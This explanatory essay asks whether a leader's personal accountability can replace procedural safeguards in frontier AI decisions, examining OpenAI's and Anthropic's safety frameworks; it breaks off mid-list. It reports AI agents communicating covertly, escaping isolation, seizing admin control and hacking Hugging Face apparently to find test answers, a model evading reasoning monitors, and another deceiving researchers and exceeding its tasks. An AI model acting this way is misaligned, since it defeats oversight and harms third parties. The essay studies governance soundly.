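# Can personal accountability substitute for procedural safeguards in high-stakes AI decisions?

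## What personal accountability and procedural safeguards are

A company that develops advanced AI has to decide whether to keep training each new model, whether to release it and whether to use it in its own work. Some models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, so a wrong decision can do great harm. Companies and regulators guard against wrong decisions with procedural safeguards and personal accountability, often together. Procedural safeguards are steps that a decision must go through, such as a test, a review or a second approval. Personal accountability means that an identified person must explain the decision and can face consequences for it. The question is whether a leader's accountability can replace the steps or whether it makes them easier to skip.

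Suppose a company has publicly promised not to release any model that, in testing, answers more than one in twenty dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Its new model passes every other test but answers four in twenty. Fixing the problem would take six weeks, and a rival is about to launch. The safety team wants to wait, but the chief executive thinks the test exaggerates the danger. She tells them to release the model and says she will take responsibility.

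Her statement may change her own position, and perhaps the behaviour of the people who hear it, but it doesn't change the model or the test result. How much it changes depends on who can make her explain herself and what they can do to her if the explanation is poor, neither of which she mentioned.

### Accountability and its neighbours

Two works on accountability for AI systems, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) and *LAAF* (2026), build on a definition from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist.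 Consequences range from fines and criminal sentences to a forced resignation or a ruined public image. They need not follow in any particular case, but they must be possible, and for Bovens this possibility separates being held to account from merely supplying information.

By this standard, the chief executive's statement adds little. If her board can summon, question and dismiss her, she was already accountable, and if nobody can, her statement does not create a forum that could. It does settle who made the decision, which has some value because outsiders often cannot find out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

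*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported a borderline case of accountability, a long public post by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Replying to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei defended nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He explained and justified his conduct, and the post drew more than 800,000 views. But he chose whether to answer, and the critic could impose little on him beyond bad publicity. In an earlier chapter, Bovens (2005) accepted even God or a person's own conscience as the forum. Such a forum is inadequate for decisions about dangerous technology, since a conscience cannot demand documents or remove anybody from office.

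Answerability and liability are easy to mistake for accountability. Answerability is the duty to explain a decision, whether or not consequences follow. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the word this way, for the reason-giving step that comes before judgement and consequences, but *LAAF* uses it for the whole accountability relationship. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm or for a breach of duty. It can fall on the company alone, in which case the chief executive may never have to explain anything.

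Moral responsibility depends on what a person knew and could have done, and she bears it even if nobody ever asks her about it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) connects it to answerability: others can first demand an answer from a responsible person, and she becomes a fitting target of blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse her conduct. Blame can also fall on people who did very little. Bovens described hierarchies in which the person at the top takes all the blame while subordinates stay out of sight, and he noted the moral objection that the punishment may then bear no relation to what that person did. The invented chief executive did make the decision, so she could hardly complain about being blamed, but by offering to take the blame she has also told her staff that they will not have to.

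### Safety frameworks, gates and overrides

In AI, many procedural safeguards are set out in a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to proceed. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Typically, the developer names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and tests its models against them. When a model nears a threshold, the developer has to add protections against misuse and theft of the model. Most frameworks also include conditions for halting release or development if the protections fall short.

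These policies call for a decision at several points in a model's life. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, includes light checks during training at each doubling of effective compute, a measure of the computing power used to make the model. More checks come before the developer opens the model to new teams, gives it new tools or uses it for significant internal operations. A full assessment comes before release and, for the most capable models, is normally repeated at least every six months. Development, release and use can each proceed only if the developer judges the risk acceptable. The developer can also rewrite the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

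A procedural safeguard is a step that an organisation sets in advance and that a decision must go through. Some safeguards only inform the decision. The Korean internet company Naver, for example, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, and sooner if their performance has grown sixfold. A gate is a safeguard that can stop the decision. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company releases a model that has reached a dangerous capability level only after a governance body has found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The AI company xAI requires that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry to qualify for deployment.

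A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval. At the AI developer Cohere, the chief scientist signs off on products, using final authority delegated by the chief executive to declare them safe and ready for customers. An override is a decision to proceed despite a failed gate or an unfavorable review. Under the OpenAI framework that METR quoted in 2025, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision after hearing from an internal advisory group, so a release against that group's advice would be an override.

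It can be hard to tell whether a leader who goes ahead has overridden a gate or used authority the policy already gave her. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten earned at least half marks for setting out how go/no-go decisions work, but the paper found it unclear who has the final say or a veto. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions.

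Accountability and gates can also overlap. Bovens counted a forum's power to block a decision among the possible consequences, and he mentioned ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate in Brussels. A board that hears the chief executive before a release and can forbid it acts as a gate. People who would rely on accountability instead of gates must therefore mean accountability after the decision.

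### The case for substitution

One measure is a substitute for another if it does the other's work in its absence. It is a complement if it makes the other work better. The case for treating a leader's accountability as a substitute for gates has four premises:

1. Committees diffuse responsibility, and procedures decay into box-ticking.
2. A named leader has something to lose.
3. Having something to lose makes the leader careful.
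4. A careful leader catches what a gate would catch.

Bovens's account of large organisations gives some support to the complaint about committees. He describes decisions that pass through many people and members who leave before anyone can see how their ideas worked out, which results in "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A 2025 version of Anthropic's framework illustrates the complaint about box-ticking. It provided for a yearly outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could have passed the company without asking whether its steps had reduced any risk.

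Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI, argues from experience that personal exposure makes leaders more careful. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he recalls that he was legally responsible for the safety of Nutrafol's products and that this kept him awake at night, which he thinks was a good thing. He argues that a checklist covers the tests somebody thought of, while personal exposure "makes you worry about what isn't on the list". Exposed leaders, he says, push their teams to look for further risks, make sure that bad news reaches them early, and will slow down even when it costs money. AI executives, by contrast, can earn billions from decisions for which only their companies pay. This is the recollection of one founder whose company did well, but his point about the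 list fits a finding by Stelling and colleagues, who gave most frameworks close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

Tsetis welcomes the companies' frameworks and wants to add personal liability for leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, underfund or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems. He is arguing for a complement to the frameworks, which is a weaker claim than the four premises make. Substitution is harder to justify because a gate both finds a fault and stops the release, and a leader who replaces it would have to do both. In the invented case, the test has already found the fault, and the chief executive, who may be perfectly conscientious, knows about it but disagrees about what it means. Exposure to liability also may not make leaders more careful, since fear might make them secretive or defensive instead. Psychologists have run experiments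 on how people think when they expect to justify themselves.

### Responsibility as a licence to bypass

Opponents of substitution can argue that saying "I will take responsibility" is worse than inadequate, because it works as a licence to bypass the safeguard. On this view, a chief executive who wants to release a model would otherwise have to get it through the safety test or persuade the safety team that the test is wrong. Once she says she will take responsibility, she needs to do neither. Discussion shifts from whether the model is dangerous to who will take the blame, and people who had objected can stop objecting with a fairly clear conscience. She has also treated the risk as hers to accept, although most of it falls on strangers.

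Freese (2026) makes a milder objection in a short commentary, *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*. Freese argues that important safeguards should survive bad judgement, a change of leadership and conflicts of interest, just as food safety does not depend on a chief executive's feelings about salmonella. Since Freese lists liability among the safeguards worth having, the objection is to relying on a leader's character, not to accountability as such. The licence claim goes further because it implies that assuming responsibility does harm even where the gates are good.

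The two sides predict different behaviour. If being personally answerable makes leaders careful, they should rarely overrule their reviewers, and should have good reasons when they do. If taking responsibility serves as permission to override objections, leaders who can offer to take the blame should overrule reviewers more readily, and the objectors should give way sooner.

### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

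In Bovens's sense of accountability, the actor gives an account after the fact. Accountability can still prevent harm, because people anticipate the forum's verdict and adjust their conduct. This deterrence is most likely to work where failures are small and fairly frequent. A supplement maker whose capsules make some customers ill will hear about it, lose money and change the recipe, and competitors will learn from its mistake.

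Some of the harms that AI developers worry about, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help or the loss of control over an autonomous system, could be irreversible or global in scale. Stelling and colleagues point out that this removes the feedback through which older industries gradually became safer. It also makes a leader's record a poor guide to her judgment. Suppose that each release like the invented one carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. A chief executive who approved twenty of them would still have about an 82% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Until one happened, her record would look the same as that of someone who had stopped all twenty releases and fixed the models first.

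If a catastrophe happens, any penalty comes too late to prevent it and is far too small to match the harm. The leader is likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm she may cause, so the threat of damages deters her much less beforehand. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, people harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belong to the forum and can demand an explanation. But the forum may be gone too, since a large enough disaster would kill many of these people.

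Consequences can come sooner if the law attaches them to a breach of duty instead of to the harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. In the invented case, such a fine could in principle follow soon after the release, before anyone was hurt. But it would fall on the company, not the chief executive, and only if the company had broken a written commitment. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

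## OpenAI: a release process with a board committee above it

OpenAI relies on both a procedure and a leader. Under its safety framework, each major model goes through tests and an internal review, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release it. Above him is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2026 this arrangement had to deal with AI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test, the first model that OpenAI placed in its highest risk category, and a successor that it decided not to release.

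### The steps before a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by helping a beginner make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

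The decision on a release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, and the risk that remains.
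4. The advisory group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive or a designee decides, and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The SSC can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group can only make recommendations, so its review cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles the group's position when necessary. Leadership may also decide without waiting for the group, which has no power to "filibuster" and is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership can therefore easily override the group. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, but does not require a leader who rejects the group's advice to record why. Two other promises partly compensate for this. Employees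 can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive, so an override would be hard to hide from the staff. OpenAI also says it will publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases.

The thresholds look more like gates, since OpenAI promises not to release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But OpenAI doesn't define that phrase with a number, and it treats test scores as one input to a "holistic judgment". The invented chief executive in the last section had to break a public promise about one answer in twenty, whereas under OpenAI's rules she could have concluded that the remaining risk was small enough.

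OpenAI's written rules also allow it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. An executive who uses this exception must announce it and defend it on stated grounds, which is more demanding than stating that she will take responsibility. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, while under pressure from its competitors.

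The board is a little further from these decisions than it was under the first version of the framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on that version, quotes a passage saying that the advisory group would send all its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time. In the 2025 version, the advisory group reports to the leadership, while the SSC gets "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports. Directors can ask for the right reports only if they know there is something to ask about, and OpenAI's directors had already found that this could be hard to know.

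### An earlier gate and a failed dismissal

Before OpenAI had a safety framework, it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor, which was supposed to approve powerful models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its search engine in India without the board's approval, the New York Times reported in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

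The journalist Keach Hagey described two more disputes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. By her account, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said so.

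If these accounts are right, the joint board lacked information more than it lacked power. It could refuse a model that somebody brought to it, but when nobody did, OpenAI's directors depended on Altman to tell them or on a colleague who happened to check.

On November 17, 2023, the directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who voted to dismiss him then left the board. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the firm's findings, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, and Altman's conduct did not make it necessary. This does not fully answer Hagey's account, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells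 them about a safety review without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

The episode matters here because dismissal is the strongest consequence a board can impose on a chief executive. The directors were a forum in Bovens's sense and used their power, but they could not make the dismissal last. A leader whom staff and investors will bring back has less to fear from the board's verdict. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the board's right to reverse particular decisions because it gave the board an option other than firing the chief executive.

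### What the attorneys general added

OpenAI announced the SSC in May 2024 and gave it oversight of major releases (OpenAI, 2025). The committee's role became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, counted twenty of them.

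Several of the concessions concern who decides on safety. When the corporation's directors make safety or security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders stand to gain. That mission is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. The SSC, now a committee of the nonprofit's board, can require the corporation to reduce a risk and can stop a release if necessary. The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and the corporation must give it the staff and money it reasonably needs.

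Altman's decision under the Preparedness Framework is thus no longer final in practice, and he cannot on his own rewrite the agreement with public officials that limits it. It is less clear whether every release needs the SSC's approval or goes ahead unless the committee steps in. In the second case, a release could go ahead simply because the committee was uninformed or busy. Not For Private Gain describes an approval right over the corporation's actions on safety and security, but notes that OpenAI has not published the contract language or said which decisions it thinks the right covers.

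Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, testified about how the committee uses its power in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, brought the lawsuit over the company's direction. Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", and that on many other occasions the committee had delayed models by asking for information or data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back. The mention of a final review suggests that the committee routinely looks at models before release, which would make it more of a checkpoint than the framework implies.

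Kolter's testimony was under oath and is good evidence that the committee's power is real. It is weaker evidence of how the committee decides, because it doesn't include the names of the models or the reasons for the delays. The lack of resistance could mean that Altman and his colleagues respect the committee's judgement, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is equipped for the job. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the corporation, although the nonprofit has hired people to give away its money. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the corporation's board. OpenAI had agreed to name a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, but had not done so after ten months. In that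 time it added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a sizeable OpenAI customer.

These criticisms come from an opponent, but most of them are factual claims that OpenAI could easily correct if they were wrong. Even so, a part-time committee that can stop a release is probably more than most of OpenAI's competitors have, since Stelling and colleagues found that most developers had no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions.

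### A second framework, without a person in it

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy separate from the Preparedness Framework, to comply with California's SB 53, the law mentioned in the last section, and the European Union's code of practice. Section 6 assigns responsibility for managing risk. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks for European purposes. OpenAI names no person in the section and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail about release decisions.

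That appendix makes the chief executive, or a designee whom OpenAI does not have to identify, the decision-maker. OpenAI wrote that policy for itself. The policy it adopted to satisfy the law assigns responsibility to two companies, and any fine for breaking it would fall on the company, not on Altman.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer policy a watered-down version of the older one. For instance, it omits the promise to halt development of a Critical model, and where OpenAI had committed to working with outside testers in some circumstances, it now says that it "may" seek their input. The newer policy also applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released, whereas the older one extends to models in internal use. OpenAI (2026) anticipated this kind of complaint when it published the newer policy, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that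 go beyond what the law requires. Keeping the two policies separate is sensible in one respect, since a company that could be fined for missing any of its ambitions would write down fewer of them. But it leaves the most demanding promises in the Preparedness Framework, which is easier to depart from.

### Warnings during a test, May to July 2026

The process described so far mainly covers releases. But the worst failure of 2026 involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the key decisions were about whether to let a test continue.

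In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models for internal use. Agents running on these models were supposed to work separately, many of them without internet access, but some found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software service, and by May 26 some had got onto the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team first observed this conduct at about the same time. OpenAI's summary of the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions no decision to stop or to continue as a result.

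OpenAI did have written rules. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for sorting and escalating problems, including those that employees raise. But an employee who saw an agent leaving notes for other agents would have had to recognise this as an incident. OpenAI only afterwards set out to define which kinds of model behaviour require escalation, and to whom.

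On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability, and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required, perhaps because a hacking test naturally produces alarming activity. OpenAI does not name them or say who, if anyone, had the authority to accept or reject their advice. In the same report it promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing activity and approving its restoration, which suggests that those rights were unclear in June.

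The agents overloaded the shared service, and it crashed on July 4. The next day, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and closed the routes they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet responders had identified the message board on June 27, eight days before the second alarm, and another team had seen signs of it in May.

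Whoever approved the restart therefore decided without facts that colleagues already had. Tsetis argued that leaders with something to lose make sure bad news reaches them early. OpenAI's experience does not directly test his claim, because its leaders did not face the personal liability he proposes. It does show that putting an identifiable person in charge is not enough to ensure that bad news reaches them. Somebody further down has to know what counts as bad news, whom to tell, and that raising it is part of their job.

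After the restart, agents found another way onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it with Hugging Face on July 20, and disclosed its part the next day. In that disclosure and its later updates, OpenAI (2026) said that the SSC was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new restrictions. These statements describe the committee's role after the intrusion. According to Not For Private Gain, it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the signals of May and June.

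OpenAI did not deny that it had missed chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as an account of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. On the day of publication, OpenAI said in the technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have".

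Outside investigators could not settle who was at fault. OpenAI commissioned two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13. That period begins on the day the tests resumed and leaves out the observations in May, the advice of June 27 and the response to the crash. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's own account of the decisions that matter most for accountability.

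### Replacing a judgement with a default

One of OpenAI's remedies bears on whether accountable people can replace procedural safeguards. The company already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous intentions, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate probably overstates the software's ability somewhat, because OpenAI had improved it with the incident in mind. Even so, an automatic alarm might well have succeeded where the on-call staff and their leaders failed.

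OpenAI has also changed what happens when staff are unsure whether to stop a test. On June 27 the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rules, staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. Staff still use their judgement, but it is now up to those who want to continue to justify doing so.

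Before that rule existed, the Preparedness Framework gave only partial guidance. It requires protections against a misbehaving model rated High before any "large-scale internal deployment", and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that took part in the breach, was rated High for cybersecurity. But OpenAI had not defined whether thousands of test runs count as a deployment, so it could run the tests without its usual monitoring and not obviously break its own policy.

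The pause that followed went beyond OpenAI's written rules, whichever of its leaders decided on it. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it had stopped one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It said this came at "great cost". The Preparedness Framework did not require a pause after an accident involving a High model. Its closest rule was a promise to review safeguards if evidence emerged that they were not working.

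Defenders of personal accountability can fairly cite this decision, since a procedure covers only the situations its writers foresaw, and someone with authority had to recognize that this one called for more. But OpenAI made the decision under press scrutiny, after its agents had broken into another company and that company had reported the attack to the police. About a month earlier, under the same leaders but without outside pressure, the test had continued.

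### Astra and a rule with a missing part

While the review continued, OpenAI was preparing a more capable model called Astra, which had played no part in the breach. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI wrote only that "we" had reached the conclusion the night before.

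OpenAI did have a rule for this situation, unlike for the accident in July. Since April 2025, the framework had required OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". In 2025 it had not yet specified any, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

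Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet a new set of controls, let other work continue, and extended the controls over time. They included isolated test environments, encryption of the model, and monitoring of everything Astra did with tools. On August 18 the company announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the revision to both the breach and the finding about Astra. On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. On September 1 it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and stated that its safeguards were good enough for release.

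OpenAI has a reasonable case that it kept its promise. In early August the rating was only a possibility, and the company had safeguards in place by the time the rating was confirmed, which is arguably all the rule required. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising standards when it needed them, and that the point of a framework is to have them ready. The group noted that the framework still lacked these standards in September, seventeen months after its last update.

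The objection seems right about the most important part, the condition for speeding up again. OpenAI set the threshold long before it knew which model would cross it, and the threshold did make the company slow down in August. But OpenAI had left the condition for speeding up undefined, and wrote it while a delayed product was waiting. That standard may still be a good one, but it gives outsiders little reason to think that OpenAI would have kept waiting if the safeguards had taken a year to build.

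OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI published a good deal of evidence for its decision. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulation based on the hardest tasks from the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

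OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitoring software, it sometimes succeeded. This finding is awkward because such monitoring was among the main remedies for the July breach. OpenAI judged the risk tolerable because the failures came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and because Astra broke fewer rules overall.

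OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its main account of the model's testing, six days after the release. The revision explained more fully how the simulated break-in test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The original version gave readers less reason to be cautious about the figure of zero.

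The release was not necessarily a mistake, but approving it required someone to weigh strong results in some tests against a loss of visibility, with no agreed way to compare them, and to accept the remaining risk. Under the framework, that person was Altman or his designee. Neither the September 1 announcement nor the September 3 overview identifies who it was.

### A model that OpenAI held back

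On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Gangwar's summary of a Wall Street Journal report (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

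It is less clear which standard the model had missed. The Preparedness Framework covers deception under safeguards, not as one of the three abilities it tracks. If OpenAI argues that a dangerous model is safe because it has good values, it should be able to point to "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. In August the company had also begun to demand stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. So the general standard was in writing before the decision. Neither text contains a pass mark, though, and "didn't quite" suggests that somebody had to judge how close the model needed to come.

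Of all OpenAI's decisions in 2026, this one is the strongest evidence for its arrangement, because the company gave up a planned product that was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But the public reports do not settle how the decision was made. The advisory group may have recommended against release and Altman agreed, in which case a review and an accountable leader worked together. Altman may have stopped a model that the group was willing to let through, in which case the restraint came from him rather than from the review. Or the SSC may have stepped in, in which case he needed a check above him. Each possibility would support a different answer to whether personal accountability can substitute for procedural safeguards.

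The decision was also easier than some that may follow. An assistant that deceives its users and opens their apps without permission is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it. We would learn more about who can block a release if customers would love the model and the safety test results were the only reason to withhold it.

### Who answered for each decision

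For releases, the rules at least identify the responsible office. The Preparedness Framework made Altman, or a person he chose, responsible for releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the SSC could have stopped the release. OpenAI has explained its reasons at length, which makes it answerable in a thin sense, but it has done so collectively, as "we". OpenAI employees, but not members of the public, may ask to see a summary of whether the advisory group was united and whether the final decision followed its advice.

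OpenAI's accounts do not identify even an office as responsible for the decisions of May to July. They refer to "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Publishing the names of the on-call staff would be unfair to people who gave advice under pressure, and would teach their successors to keep quiet. Those reasons do not apply to the leaders who let the tests resume, or to those who had left it unclear who could stop the tests. OpenAI's summary of the incident describes new controls and procedures but mentions no consequences for any individual.

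The SSC can demand documents that outsiders cannot, so it could close some of these gaps if it told the public some of what it found. The agreements with the attorneys general require the corporation to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain what the committee knew before the breach and when it has delayed a model. The public's knowledge of the two formal delays comes from Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit that a competitor brought.

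## Anthropic: two executives approve, the board and a trust are told

At OpenAI it is often unclear who made a safety decision, but a board committee can stop a release. Anthropic has nearly the opposite arrangement. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, identifies the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, as the two people who decide. In most cases nobody else has to agree. The board hears about the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body that elects directors and is meant to have no financial interest in the company.

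Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a rule that certain models could not proceed without certain safeguards. It then dropped most of that rule but kept the approval by two executives, so its record in 2026 is a partial test of what accountable leaders do when procedural safeguards are weaker.

### From required safeguards to a written argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a promise not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safety measures keep the risk acceptable. To carry this out, the company paired capability thresholds with required safeguards. For instance, a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon required the protections Anthropic calls ASL-3, which include software that screens conversations for dangerous requests. Anthropic's own staff judged whether a model had crossed a threshold,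 and they could be wrong. But once they found that it had, the safeguards had to be in place before the company went ahead, even if the chief executive thought them unnecessary.

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, on February 24. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists side by side what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. The two lists differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and publish findings. These are plans to do certain work, whereas the recommendation is to reach a certain level of safety. Anthropic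 says that it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic has replaced the old condition with a Risk Report, published every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. Under version 3, someone has to find this argument convincing, whereas version 2.2 required someone to show that the safeguards existed.

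Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a cautious developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledges this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still makes some firm promises. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It also promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all its closest competitors are better protected. But it warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, and the promise to delay under the first condition lapses once Anthropic no longer believes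 it has a significant lead. In April 2026 it added that it may also pause in other circumstances, which allows its leaders to be cautious but doesn't require it.

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest version on November 6, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

### Who approves a Risk Report

Section 3.4 of the policy sets out the procedure:

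1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment as well.
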